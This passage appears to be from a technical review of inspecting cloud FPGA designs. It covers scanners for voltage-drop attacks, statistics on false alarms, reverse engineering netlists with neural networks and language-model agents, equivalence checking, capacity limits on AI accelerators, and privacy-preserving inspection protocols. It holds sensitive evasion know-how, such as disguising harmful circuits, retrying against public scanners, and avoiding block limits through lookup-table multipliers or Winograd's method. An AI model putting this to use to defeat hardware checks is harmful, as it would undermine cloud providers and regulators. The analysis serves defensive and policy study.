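Pattern searches work well for oscillators because a loop is either in the netlist or not. Researchers have since shown that ordinary circuits can also cause harmful voltage drops. An encryption circuit, for instance, switches many wires at once when it scrambles data. Many modified copies of this circuit working together can disturb the rest of the chip, even though every part is clocked and the design contains no forbidden loop. Attackers can also make harmful circuits harder to spot by mixing them with harmless ones.

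Harmful circuits are difficult to catch because the harm depends on how much their wires switch, which depends partly on data that arrives only after the inspection. A telecommunications company might rent an FPGA to encrypt traffic on dozens of channels, and an attacker might fill one with similar encryption circuits to cause a voltage drop. A provider could limit how many such circuits a design may run at once, but customers then couldn't make full use of the large FPGAs they rent.

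Power estimates can also miss harmful circuits, because the estimator's default assumptions suit normal designs. La and colleagues found that harmful circuits can switch about 100 times faster. An inspector who assumed the worst case for every wire would reject many harmless designs. Faster voltage sensors on the FPGA might catch some harmful circuits as they start, but the provider would have to stop them within a tiny fraction of a second.

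### Neural networks that examine netlists

Alrahis and colleagues trained a neural network on examples instead of writing rules for ordinary-looking attacks. Their scanner, MaliGNNoma, converts the netlist into a graph, which is a map of points and connections, and labels each point with one of 37 types, such as a signal or a logical operation. A graph neural network then processes this map in rounds. In each round, it combines each point's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after two rounds a point's numbers reflect its surroundings two steps away. The network then adds up the results for the whole design and classifies the design as harmful or harmless.

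A third round sharply reduced accuracy, to about 77%. Each point then combined information from so many others that different parts of the circuit began to look alike.

The test set had 115 netlists. The 68 harmful ones were 30 oscillators, 31 attacks made from encryption and hashing circuits, and 7 attacks hidden among harmless circuits. The 47 harmless designs came mostly from public collections and included a Bitcoin miner, an artificial neural network and ordinary encryption circuits. The researchers ran every design on a real FPGA and confirmed that the harmful ones caused faults in neighbouring circuits.

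MaliGNNoma tested its network by leaving out one netlist, training on the others, and checking whether the network classified the omitted one correctly, repeating this for all 115. The network made two mistakes, missing one oscillator and wrongly flagging one of the eight harmless encryption designs. It caught all 38 attacks that were built from ordinary circuits or hidden among them, the kind that pattern searches would be most likely to miss.

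Alrahis and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.24% and a precision of 97.88%. Accuracy is the share of all designs the scanner classifies correctly, and precision is the share of flagged designs that are harmful. Two mistakes out of 115 designs match the reported accuracy. However, 67 harmful designs out of 68 flagged would give a precision of 98.5%, slightly higher than reported, so the researchers may have averaged it differently.

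These results are promising, but 47 harmless designs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. One error in 47 is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 11%. Many of the netlists also belonged to the same families, so the network had usually trained on netlists similar to the one it had to classify. A new kind of attack or a large commercial design would be a harder test. The test designs ran on a much smaller FPGA than F1's and used at most half of it.

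MaliGNNoma also does not try to detect circuits that spy on a neighbour through voltage changes. Alrahis and colleagues suggest that a separate timing analysis could find those. Their comparison with older scanners deserves some caution because they did not run those scanners. They credited each one with catching every attack its makers said it could detect and no others, which gave FPGADefender a score of 66.9%.

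To help a human reviewer, a second program marks the parts of the circuit that most influenced the decision. In an example with an oscillator attached to an adder, it marked the oscillator. But in attacks made from encryption circuits, the whole design contributes to the harm, and the marked parts may be scattered across it. The marks would therefore help the reviewer least with these designs, which are also the hardest to judge.

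### Learning from raw bitstreams

*Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues, 2026) describes BLADEI, a scanner that treats the bitstream as a string of bytes and so skips the slow step of reconstructing a netlist from it. It counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, adds a few other statistics, and combines them with patterns that a neural network finds in a 4,096-byte sample.

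BLADEI looks for Trojans, which are hidden additions to a design that leak data or make it misbehave. The researchers repeatedly compiled 23 designs from Trust-Hub, a public collection of Trojan examples, with different placement and routing settings to produce 1,383 bitstreams, some with Trojans and some without. In the test, BLADEI caught 127 Trojans and missed seven. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged bitstreams that contain Trojans) with the share of Trojans caught, was 0.91 out of a possible 1.

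The researchers do not report the number of false alarms, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. They set aside a fifth of the bitstreams, about 277, for testing. If BLADEI classified 91% of those correctly, its average in a related test, it made about 25 mistakes. Seven were missed Trojans, which leaves about 18 false alarms among some 143 harmless files, or about one in eight.

An earlier version did better on an easier test. *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (Stahle-Smith, 2025) reported an F1 score of 0.97 and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, but on only 122 samples based on two types of design. Although the method changed between versions, which makes the comparison inexact, the lower score on a more varied set is a reason to expect a further drop on designs from thousands of unrelated customers. The 1,383 bitstreams also come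 from only 23 designs, and the researchers do not say whether they kept all versions of a design out of training when they tested on it. If they didn't, BLADEI may partly have recognised designs it had seen in training.

Nobody has shown that BLADEI can detect power hammering. Its makers have not tested it against someone who deliberately changes a bitstream's statistics without changing what the circuit does. No scanner of this kind can examine an encrypted bitstream, because good encryption makes the file look like random data. A cloud provider has little need for the method, since it receives the netlist. The method would be more useful to someone who has only the finished file, such as a device owner who has downloaded an update.

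### Ten harmful designs among 10,000

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if harmful designs are rare. Suppose customers submit 10,000 designs, ten of them harmful, and the scanner catches 98% of harmful designs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It would flag about 10 harmful designs and 200 harmless ones. The 98% and 2% rates are assumptions, not measurements from any cloud service, though they are close to MaliGNNoma's results on its small test set.

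The scanner would catch 9.8 of the ten harmful designs on average. It would also flag about 200 (2%) of the other 9,990, so only about one in 21 flagged designs would be harmful.

MaliGNNoma's precision was far higher because 59% of the designs in its test were harmful. The table keeps the assumed rates the same and changes only the number of harmful designs.

| Harmful designs per 10,000 | Harmful designs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
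|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 10 | About 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 5,913, as in MaliGNNoma's test set | 5,795 | 82 | 99% |

No provider has published how many harmful designs it receives, but most customers who pay to rent an FPGA presumably want to use it. The first two rows are therefore probably the most realistic.

The provider could have a person examine every flagged design. If each review took an hour, checking 210 alarms to find ten harmful circuits would take 210 hours. That might be acceptable for a cloud company, but an FPGA maker that checked 20,000 builds a day, as in the earlier example, would get about 400 false alarms daily. If each reviewer worked six hours a day, the maker would need about 67 of them for the false alarms alone.

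If a second scanner had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 200 false alarms to four and still confirm 9.6 of the harmful designs. In practice, the two scanners would probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a harmless design full of encryption circuits or miss a well-disguised attack.

Exact rules cause false alarms too. AWS's ban on loops, for example, ruled out one that DjordjeM never intended to close. MaliGNNoma similarly flags a design with a single oscillator, which is too weak to cause a fault. But a customer can understand a ban on loops and redesign the circuit to comply, whereas a customer whose design gets a bad score from a neural network may not know what to change.

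The 98% detection rate also applies only to a single submission, and an attacker whose design is refused can change the circuit and try again. If each new version had an independent 2% chance of passing, 35 attempts would give about an even chance of success. MaliGNNoma's code is public, so an attacker could improve those odds by testing designs on a private copy before submitting them. A provider could investigate accounts with repeated refusals, but it would also end up investigating honest engineers who kept revising an unusual design.

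## Could an inspector tell what a design is for?

A scanner can find a combinational loop because the loop has a definite place in the netlist, but a forbidden use has no such place. For example, a rule might prohibit running AI models above a certain size on an unlicensed FPGA. No single multiplier is illegal under this rule, and although a design that breaks it may contain thousands of them, so may a radar or a video encoder.

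Whether the design breaks the rule depends on how its parts work together and on what the owner sends to the chip after the design has loaded, especially the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). An inspector with the netlist can study the parts and their connections, but the weights and the software usually arrive later.

An inspector with a netlist could therefore learn at most what the circuit can compute. Researchers have worked on this for two decades, mostly to detect tampering or to find out how easily a competitor could steal a design.

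### From gates back to modules

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware. They divide the analysis of a netlist into four steps: splitting it into groups of related elements, working out what each group does, combining the groups into a description of the algorithm, and interpreting that algorithm in its setting. Most research deals with the first two steps. A regulator would need the last one, which the reviewers call sensemaking. The only method they found for it was manual analysis by experts.

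The early steps rely on clues that survive compilation. An engineer's source code might define one 32-bit register, but the netlist contains 32 separate one-bit registers with no names. A program can regroup them by looking for registers that share control signals and exchange data with the same neighbours. Adders are easier to find because FPGAs have special wiring for carry bits, so a run of connected carry elements usually belongs to an adder or a counter. The program can then use a solver to prove that the outputs equal the sum of the inputs.

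Graph neural networks can use such clues too. The one that Alrahis and colleagues trained classified each design as a whole. Another, GNN-RE, described in *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022), predicts which kind of sub-circuit each gate belongs to. *A Deep Learning-Based FPGA Function Block Detection Method* (2020) converts the bitstream into an image and searches it with image recognition instead of analyzing the netlist.

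Test sets in this field are often small. *ReIGNN* (2021), which separates the registers that control a circuit's state from those that hold data, used 40 circuits made by compiling ten designs with four settings each. The test netlists were not in the training set, but ten designs are too few to show how well the method would work on a circuit from an unknown designer. The developers of *RELIC-GNN* (2025), a later method for the same task, say it supports netlists with millions of gates, so size alone may not prevent automatic analysis.

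An inspector at a cloud company would have some advantages over these researchers. Almost all published methods assume a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic for someone who photographs a chip layer by layer. A cloud customer, however, submits the actual netlist, in which arithmetic and memory blocks appear by name. Other weaknesses would still matter. Karadağ and colleagues criticise tests on netlists that had not been through the usual optimisation or that contained only arithmetic. They also tried to reproduce the main results of papers with published code or data and succeeded for only seven, so a regulator should be cautious about any accuracy figure from this literature.

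### A phone chip that took an expert to explain

In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) carried out all four steps on a small iPhone 7 FPGA that Apple calls Maggie. Its netlist had 5,046 elements, including 3,241 look-up tables and only four arithmetic blocks. The researchers already knew its general purpose from patents, phone software and leaked circuit diagrams. Maggie controls the Taptic Engine, which makes the phone vibrate when someone presses the home button.

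Using software and manual work, they assigned 83% of the gates to structures such as registers and adders. The control logic was harder to identify because published methods rely on it forming a small, separate cluster, but in Maggie more than 5,000 gates were all connected to each other through feedback paths.

The team therefore put a custom circuit board between Maggie and the rest of the phone, recorded the signals while the circuit ran, and replayed them in a simulator. Each of the four arithmetic blocks performed a changing sequence of operations that depended on incoming data and instructions. The researchers converted these sequences into a Python program and confirmed that its output matched the recordings. They then needed a signal-processing expert to understand the program. With the expert's help, they identified a series of filters and a control loop that corrects the movement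 of the vibrating part.

An inspector would have to decide what a design is for before the customer had ever run it, so there would be no recordings of it in use. The customer could supply sample data, but a customer with something to hide would choose harmless samples.

Klix and colleagues then automated parts of their method and tested it on six other designs, each compiled for AMD and Lattice chips. They verified the function of 94% of the carry chains, but the share of all combinational logic that they could prove to be arithmetic ranged from 1% to 91% and averaged 32%. This share was high for signal-processing designs, such as a Fourier transform and a circuit that finds edges in images, and low for small processors, which consist mostly of control logic. The method should therefore suit AI accelerators, which contain a lot of arithmetic, but it reveals least about processors, whose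 purpose depends most on software loaded later.

### Language models as reverse engineers

Large language models have recently made it much easier to turn a netlist back into readable source code. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes a method called LOCA, which divides the netlist into cones, each containing all the logic that determines the next values of a group of related registers. Several AI agents each rewrite one cone as short source code, and a formal checker either proves the rewrite correct or returns an input on which it fails. Other agents then combine the pieces. In a counter, for example, a chain of basic gates becomes the expression "counter + 1".

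The researchers counted a run as successful if the new code was provably equivalent to the netlist and had lost more than 60% of its basic logical operators. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of 21 combinations of language model and design, compared with six when the model received the whole netlist at once. On five designs not used in development, two of them unpublished, LOCA succeeded in 47 of 55 runs across three commercial models. With the cheapest model, a run typically cost less than a dollar. LOCA also recovered a small RISC-V processor in all three attempts with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, for about $6 each.

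To check whether the models were remembering public designs, the team changed a well-known serial controller in four places and gave the whole netlist to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model had recovered the original in four of five attempts, but it failed on the altered version all five times. LOCA, using a smaller model, recovered the altered version in all three runs. Anyone buying an inspection tool should ask for tests like this, since a tool that recognises only published circuits would miss a new accelerator.

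Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, used a language model to recover circuits that have no registers. They recovered all 30 netlists from a design contest and proved the results correct. They also found correct code for each of 100 truth tables, which list a circuit's output for every input. The code was readable for 80 of them.

One of these tables had eight input bits and eight output bits. The software held four of the input bits fixed and varied the other four. The output rose in a straight line with a slope equal to the fixed number. With the fixed bits set to 4, for example, the outputs were 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on. This suggested that the circuit multiplied two four-bit numbers, and a check of all 256 input combinations confirmed it.

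Some of the other circuits calculated in BF16 and FP8, two compact number formats that AI developers use widely. An inspector who found thousands of such units would have good reason to suspect a neural network. A customer could avoid leaving this clue by using 8-bit whole numbers, which are common in both AI accelerators and signal processing.

These methods have worked only on fairly small circuits. The largest circuit on which LOCA succeeded had 20,794 gates, and an earlier version did that in one of two runs. The final version's largest had 4,909 gates, and it succeeded in one of four runs. The FPGA in Amazon's F2 machines has about 1.3 million look-up tables, each of which can do the work of several gates. AI accelerators may be easier to inspect than their size suggests, because they consist largely of copies of one small unit, and an inspector who understood one copy could search for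 the rest. But neither group tested a complete AI accelerator.

Someone must also interpret the recovered code. Efe and colleagues asked a small language model questions about how one simple circuit behaved. It answered 44% correctly from versions close to the original gates, and 82–87% from versions with at least 40% fewer basic operators. The questions were about the circuit's outputs, so a model could answer them all without knowing what the circuit was meant to be used for.

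### Disguised designs

A customer who expected an inspection might try to make a design hard to read. Efe and colleagues tested five ways of scrambling a netlist without changing what it does, such as duplicating registers or giving parts misleading names. LOCA still succeeded in 35 of 39 runs. *GNN4IP* (2021) reports that a neural network that scores how alike two circuits are also matched disguised versions of known test circuits to the originals. An inspector could keep a library of published accelerators, including the OpenTPU design that the Harvard lab adapted, and look for close copies, though a newly written accelerator might not resemble any of them.

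Logic locking is a stronger disguise, in which the designer adds gates that make the circuit work properly only when it receives a secret key. LOCA could rewrite the locked circuits, but it never recovered the original design in eight runs. GPT-6.1-sol guessed the right key in 69 of 120 attempts, but someone without the original can't tell which guesses are right.

In *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) note that GNN-RE can still recognise functions in a locked circuit, and propose a more thorough method. They rebuild the circuit from two types of gate, write the gates as a string of 0s and 1s, encrypt the string, and build the scrambled circuit that the encrypted string describes. A second circuit corrects the scrambled outputs if the user supplies the right key.

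An FPGA customer could supply such a key after inspection. However, unlike a thief, an inspector can refuse any design they can't understand. This would be unfair to companies that lock their circuits to protect trade secrets, unless they were willing to give the inspector the key.

A customer might also hide a second mode that starts only after a secret sequence of inputs. Efe and colleagues tested a similar case by adding a small circuit that kept the main design locked until it received the right sequence. A low-cost language model recovered the sequence from the netlist in 52 of 60 attempts. This is encouraging, but the original designs had fewer than 900 gates each, and a hidden mode would be harder to find in a design a thousand times larger.

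### What equivalence checking can prove

LOCA and RTLREX both depend on equivalence checking, which determines whether two circuits always give the same outputs for the same inputs. This question is decidable for combinational circuits, meaning a program can always answer it eventually. A circuit with n input bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs, so the program could try them all.

A circuit with 16 input bits has 65,536 possible input combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. One of the contest netlists has 830 input bits and about 10²⁵⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Checking programs therefore analyze the circuits' structure, which is often quick. But deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. Although a single input that produces different outputs proves that two circuits differ, no known method can prove every matching pair equal in a reasonable time,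 and most experts doubt that one exists.

Circuits with many multipliers are especially difficult, which is unfortunate for anyone who wants to inspect AI accelerators. Tang and colleagues handled them partly with algebra. Take a half adder, which adds two bits, a and b. It outputs a sum bit s, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and a carry bit c, which is 1 if both are. In ordinary arithmetic, s = a + b − 2ab and c = ab. The carry counts double, so the total output is

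s + 2c = (a + b − 2ab) + 2ab = a + b

This proves the circuit correct for all inputs without trying any of them. For larger circuits, the researchers combined many of these small proofs. They also criticise an earlier tool for reporting a match whenever it ran out of time without finding a difference. The tool should have reported "unknown", and a maker would need a policy for designs with that result.

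Circuits with registers are even harder to check, because a checker must consider what the circuit has stored as well as its current inputs. A thousand one-bit registers have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. The question is still decidable because that number is finite. The proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop applies to machines with unlimited memory, which no FPGA has.

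Even a perfect checker would need a second circuit to compare the design with. *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders, 2021) compares a compiled design with its trusted source to make sure the design software hasn't added anything malicious. The method caught the changes the researchers planted, but it was fragile. In an early attempt, the design software removed one unnecessary register from a simple 32-bit counter, and a commercial checker could no longer match the counter to its source. The researchers also warn that such tools can't handle modern designs with millions of gates.

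A maker could still use equivalence checking to reduce its workload. If an engineer changed only the placement and routing of an approved design, the maker could prove that the logic was the same and renew the approval without another review.

However, there is no reference circuit for "running a forbidden AI model". An inspector could compare a submission with a known accelerator, but if the customer had changed a single output for a single input, the checker would correctly report that the circuits differed, even though the change would hardly affect a neural network. Engineers also build slightly inaccurate adders on purpose, to save space and power. These aren't equivalent to exact adders, but *AppGNN* (2022) uses a graph neural network to recognise them. Methods based on resemblance are therefore better suited than formal proof to judging purpose, but they can flag harmless designs and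 miss forbidden ones.

### The same bitstream on Monday and Tuesday

Suppose a company submits an overlay, a programmable processor built from FPGA logic. It contains a 64-by-64 grid of multiply-and-add units and takes its instructions from software on a nearby server. The inspector correctly works out that it multiplies matrices. The company says it wants to find cracks in photographs of bridges, which is allowed, and the maker signs the design.

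On Monday, the company runs its crack-detection model. One layer is a 256-by-256 matrix of weights, which is too large for the grid, so the software splits it into 16 blocks of 64 by 64. It sends each block to the FPGA with an instruction to multiply the block by the image data and add the result to a running total.

On Tuesday, the company runs a language model that the rule forbids. One of its layers has 4,096 by 4,096 weights, so the software cuts it into 4,096 blocks and sends the same instruction once for each. The bitstream has not changed, so its hash is the same, the maker's signature is still valid, and the chip loads it on both days.

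The inspector made no mistake, and the company didn't need to disguise anything. Accelerators often keep the same FPGA design and load new weights, because compiling a new design can take hours, while loading weights may take seconds. *Fast Inner-Product Algorithms and Architectures for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2023) describes an FPGA accelerator that runs machine-learning applications under the control of Python software on the host computer. *A survey on FPGA-based accelerator for ML models* (2024) lists Light-OPU, an overlay built for small image-recognition networks.

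Some designs store a model's weights inside the FPGA, and an inspector might find those weights in the submitted file. But even the F2 chip has only about 43 megabytes of memory within its programmable logic. At one byte per weight, that holds about half a percent of a model with 8 billion weights. A circuit can also usually overwrite this memory after it starts.

An inspector could require the overlay to check a signature on every model before running it, but the overlay would have to check the instructions as well as the weights. Most language models also multiply matrices that are both calculated from the user's text, so the overlay must accept some matrices that nobody has signed. A customer who controlled the instructions could pass in forbidden weights as one of these matrices. Someone would also have to review every new model and program. The maker would then be regulating software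 and would have to refuse every overlay that lacked these checks.

General-purpose soft processors raise the same problem, since they can run any program that fits in memory. The small RISC-V processor that LOCA recovered handles one bit at a time, so it would run a large model too slowly to be useful. This suggests judging a design by how fast it could run a model instead of by what it is for.

### Limiting capacity instead

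An inspector can easily count the arithmetic blocks in a netlist and refuse any design with too many. To see what such a limit would achieve, consider the VU47P, the FPGA in F2 machines. AMD's data sheets give it 9,024 arithmetic blocks and a top speed for those blocks, in the fastest version of the chip, of 891 million clock ticks a second. Each block can do one multiplication and one addition per tick, so the peak rate is

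9,024 blocks × 2 operations × 891 million ticks ≈ 16 trillion operations per second

With 8-bit numbers, a designer can often fit two multiplications into each block, which doubles the rate to about 32 trillion. Practical designs run slower, and at 300 million ticks a second the chip would reach about 11 trillion.

| | AMD VU47P | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 32 trillion | 1,979 trillion | About 4,500 trillion |
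| High-bandwidth memory | 16 GB | 80 GB | About 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 460 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | About 8,000 GB/s |

The B200 is one generation newer than the H100, and Nvidia's arithmetic figures for both chips exclude the speedup from skipping zeros. At peak rates, about 61 of these FPGAs would match one H100, and about 140 would match one B200. Matching the 100,000 H100s of a frontier training system would take more than 6 million FPGAs. Some Versal chips are several times faster than the VU47P because they include ready-made AI processors, but they are still far slower than Nvidia's data-centre chips.

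The gap is much smaller when a trained language model answers one user. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory once. A model with 8 billion one-byte weights takes up 8 gigabytes. The FPGA can read 460 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most about 57 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. An H100 could produce at most about 419, or about seven times as many.

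This use needs very little arithmetic. The FPGA would do one multiplication for each weight it read, or 460 billion a second. At 300 million clock cycles a second, with each block doing two multiplications per cycle, that takes about 770 blocks. A limit of 1,000 blocks, a ninth of the chip's total, would not slow the model down.

#### Which legitimate designs would a limit catch?

A 5G base station with 64 antennas and 16 separate data streams has to combine every stream for every antenna, which is also a matrix multiplication. If it handles 100 million samples a second, and each combination takes four ordinary multiplications, it needs

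64 × 16 × 4 × 100 million ≈ 410 billion multiplications per second

The base station's numbers usually need more than 8 bits, so each block would do only one multiplication per tick, and the design would use about 1,370 blocks at the same clock speed. The limit of 1,000 blocks would therefore stop the base station but permit the language model. Radar, medical scanners and scientific simulations use similar mathematics, and many of their designs would exceed the limit too.

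Customers could also evade the count by building multipliers out of look-up tables. If each one took 100 tables, the VU47P would have room for about 13,000 multipliers, which is more than its number of arithmetic blocks. Customers could also use a method that the mathematician Shmuel Winograd published in 1968, which replaces about half the multiplications with additions. For the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4), a circuit would normally calculate 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Winograd's method calculates (1 + 4) × (2 + 3) = 25 and subtracts 1 × 2 and 3 × 4, which also gives 11. In a large matrix multiplication, the circuit can calculate the subtracted products once and reuse them many times, so they add little work. The *Fast Inner-Product* accelerator uses this method on a real FPGA.

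Limiting memory bandwidth would affect language models more directly. The VU47P's fast memory has 32 ports, and an inspector could allow a design to use only four. The model would then produce about seven tokens a second for one user. But if the circuit served eight users at once, it could read each weight once and use it eight times, which would bring the total back to 57 tokens a second. A smaller model would also stay fast. The limit would also penalise customers who had paid for this chip because their work needs fast memory.

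A ban on network links, like the one Azure applies to its rented cards, would hinder large clusters but not a model that fits on one chip. It would also rule out 5G equipment, network switches and stock-trading systems, whose makers often choose FPGAs because data can go straight from a cable into the circuit.

A maker could use these limits to select designs for closer review instead of refusing them outright. If a tenth of the 20,000 daily builds in the earlier example exceeded a limit, and each review took an hour, the maker would need about 333 reviewers. The reviewers could ask each customer what software the design would run, but they could not check the answer from the netlist.

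## Can a design be checked without handing it over?

Cloud inspectors read the customer's design, which for many customers is their main trade secret. A company that has spent years on a faster matrix multiplier might have to show it to a cloud provider with a competing AI service, or to an FPGA maker that sells its own ready-made circuits.

Encrypting a design would keep it secret, but nobody could then check it for combinational loops, because the encrypted file looks like random data. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi, 2020) describes the protection of customers' designs as one of the basic questions that research on cloud FPGAs had left open.

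Keeping a design secret from the cloud provider is fairly easy if the provider doesn't have to check it. *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which only authorised FPGAs can decrypt a customer's bitstream, and the cloud provider just stores and forwards it. Checking an FPGA's identity took about 4 milliseconds, and the decryption software took about a fifth of a second on a small Arm processor. But without the key, the provider can't inspect the circuit.

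AWS's build script encrypts design checkpoints by default, but La and colleagues say this only obscures the design. AWS has to turn the checkpoint into a bitstream, which corresponds exactly to the placed and routed netlist. Someone at AWS could therefore generate the bitstream, read the logic functions from it and write them back into the netlist. La and colleagues conclude that customers have to trust the provider, though they do not report that AWS has ever recovered a design this way.

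### Checking inside a protected processor area

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Intel's version is called SGX. Zeitouni and Sadeghi, with four other researchers, used it for FPGA inspection in *Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs* (2021). A check of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The provider starts an agreed inspection program inside the protected area.
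2. The processor signs a statement containing a hash of the program. The customer checks the signature and the hash.
3. The customer encrypts the design with a key that only this program can use, and uploads it.
4. The program decrypts the design, checks it and, if it passes, produces the bitstream.
5. The program encrypts the bitstream for a trusted shell on the FPGA, which decrypts and loads it.

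*A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment* (Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes TruFPGA, a system that lets the provider learn that a design passed without seeing it. In the prototype, the trusted shell took up less than 1% of the FPGA. The bigger drawback is that compilation took 3.21 times as long.

The customer still has to trust Intel, the FPGA maker and whoever wrote the inspection program. Researchers have broken SGX's protection several times, and a provider that owns the server has the physical access that some of these attacks need. The provider could also pose as the protected program during the key exchange, read the design and pass it on. TruFPGA guards against this by having the FPGA maker run a service that confirms each chip's identity. Panoff and colleagues think this makes the system less practical, but a maker that signed designs would already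 be running a similar service.

If designs had to carry the maker's signature, the maker could put a secondary signing key inside the protected area. The program would then sign each design that passed, and no employee would need to see the design.

### Checking on the customer's own computer

Panoff and colleagues propose a protocol called DS+DLD (DecryptStrapper and Dually Leveraged Deployment), which moves the inspection to the customer's computer. The provider then needs a reason to believe the results, so the protocol uses two pieces of trusted hardware: a security chip in the customer's computer and a module called DecryptStrapper on the FPGA.

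1. The customer starts the computer from a disk image that the provider supplies, which can only check and compile designs. The security chip keeps a running hash of the software and shuts the computer down if anything unexpected runs.
2. The provider sends its rules in encrypted form, so that only the disk image can read them, and DecryptStrapper sends a key for this session.
3. The customer supplies the source code. The image checks the source, the netlist, the placed and routed design and the bitstream, and records a 1 or a 0 for each rule.
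4. The image hashes the list of results and the bitstream separately. It combines the two hashes with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, and encrypts the combination for the provider.
5. The image encrypts the bitstream, using the bitstream's own hash as the key. The customer adds a second layer of encryption with the session key and uploads the file.
6. The provider knows which results a harmless design should give. It hashes those and uses XOR again to recover the bitstream's hash.
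7. DecryptStrapper uses the recovered hash and the session key to remove both layers of encryption. It hashes the bitstream and loads it only if the two hashes match.

This ties the results to the bitstream. Suppose, for example, that hashes are only four bits long. The bitstream's hash is 1011, and the expected results have the hash 0110. The image combines them into 1101. The provider combines 1101 with 0110 and gets 1011, which unlocks the bitstream. If the design breaks a rule, the hash of the results might be 0011, and the image would send 1000. The provider would combine that with 0110 and get 1110, which is the wrong key.

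This works only if customers can't guess the expected results. If every harmless design passed every rule, a customer could calculate the hash of a perfect score and attach it to any bitstream. Panoff and colleagues therefore add decoy rules that harmless designs are supposed to fail. Twenty unpredictable answers would give about a million combinations, and DecryptStrapper alerts the provider after each wrong guess. A regulator could presumably publish the real rules and keep only the decoys secret.

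The decoys also make the protocol inflexible. It has only one list of expected answers, so a single unexpected answer blocks even a harmless design. The provider learns only that the hashes don't match, so it can't tell the customer which rule caused the problem, and an honest engineer wouldn't know what to fix.

Customers don't have to trust the disk image completely, because they control what leaves the computer. Apart from the encrypted bitstream, the image produces only small files of fixed length, which leaves little room to smuggle out a design. A customer could also compile the same design separately, use its hash to open the first layer of encryption, and confirm that the image hadn't added anything. This works only if both compilations produce exactly the same bitstream.

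But both sides have to trust the makers of the two security modules and a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for their keys. The provider also has to trust that a customer with physical access to the computer can't extract the rules from it. Panoff and colleagues suggest requiring computers with encrypted internal connections, so an ordinary office machine might not qualify.

#### How long it would take

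Panoff and colleagues estimated the delay from separate timings instead of measuring a complete system. By their figures, encrypting, decrypting and hashing a 40-megabyte bitstream would take about 2.5 seconds, most of it on the FPGA. They estimated that DS+DLD would be 1.06 to 3 times as fast as TruFPGA when compilation is included.

These estimates may leave out the time needed to hash the disk image. The researchers assume an image of 20 or 200 gigabytes. At the speed they measured, hashing would take about 71 seconds for the smaller image and about 12 minutes for the larger. If this happened in every session, DS+DLD could be slower than TruFPGA for short builds. DS+DLD also needs an FPGA with DecryptStrapper built permanently into the hardware, so it couldn't protect designs on existing chips that lack such a module.

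### Proving a property without revealing the netlist

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A customer could use one to prove that a secret netlist obeys a rule. *Pythia* (Mouris and Tsoutsos) uses such proofs to show what a circuit does without disclosing its netlist, and *zk-Sherlock* (Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, 2022) uses them to show that a circuit contains no Trojans.

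Shen, Huang and Jin (2026) say in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* that all earlier methods for checking secret hardware relied on running tests. Tests can easily miss a rare trigger. If a hidden mode starts only after one particular 32-bit input, a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding it.

Shen and colleagues instead use equivalence checking to prove that a secret circuit matches a public one. Their method, ZK-CEC, gives both circuits the same inputs and compares the outputs. It then expresses the claim "at least one output differs" as a long logical formula and proves that the formula can never be true.

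The proof combines short conditions until it reaches the contradiction. Suppose a formula requires "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y". The first two conditions require y to be true, whatever x is. The third requires y to be false, so no values of x and y can satisfy all three. A proof about a real circuit may need a great many steps like this.

#### How the steps stay secret

To keep the steps secret, the customer commits to each value in the proof before the inspector checks it. The inspector has a secret number Δ and, for each value, a random number v. For a secret value u, the customer receives

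q = v + u × Δ

Suppose all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, and Δ is 37, v is 20 and u is 5. Then 20 + 37 × 5 = 205, so q is the remainder, 3. The customer knows 5 and 3, and the inspector knows 37 and 20, so neither can work out the other's numbers. To claim later that u was 6, the customer would need to produce a q of 40, which is 3 plus Δ. They would have to guess Δ, with about a 1 in 100 chance of success. Real systems use much larger numbers. The two sides can also add and multiply committed values without revealing them, which lets the inspector check every step of the proof.

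When the formula is secret, a dishonest customer could also add two contradictory conditions, such as "x" and "not x", and then appear to prove anything. Shen and colleagues prevent this by splitting the formula into a secret part for the customer's circuit and a public part for everything else, and checking that the parts fit together properly. The inspector still learns the approximate number of gates and the size of the proof.

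#### How large a circuit the proofs can handle

ZK-CEC works only for circuits without registers. Shen and colleagues highlight the example of the S-box, a component of AES encryption that takes eight input bits. An S-box is far simpler than a complete accelerator. Someone who could see it could test all 256 possible inputs almost instantly.

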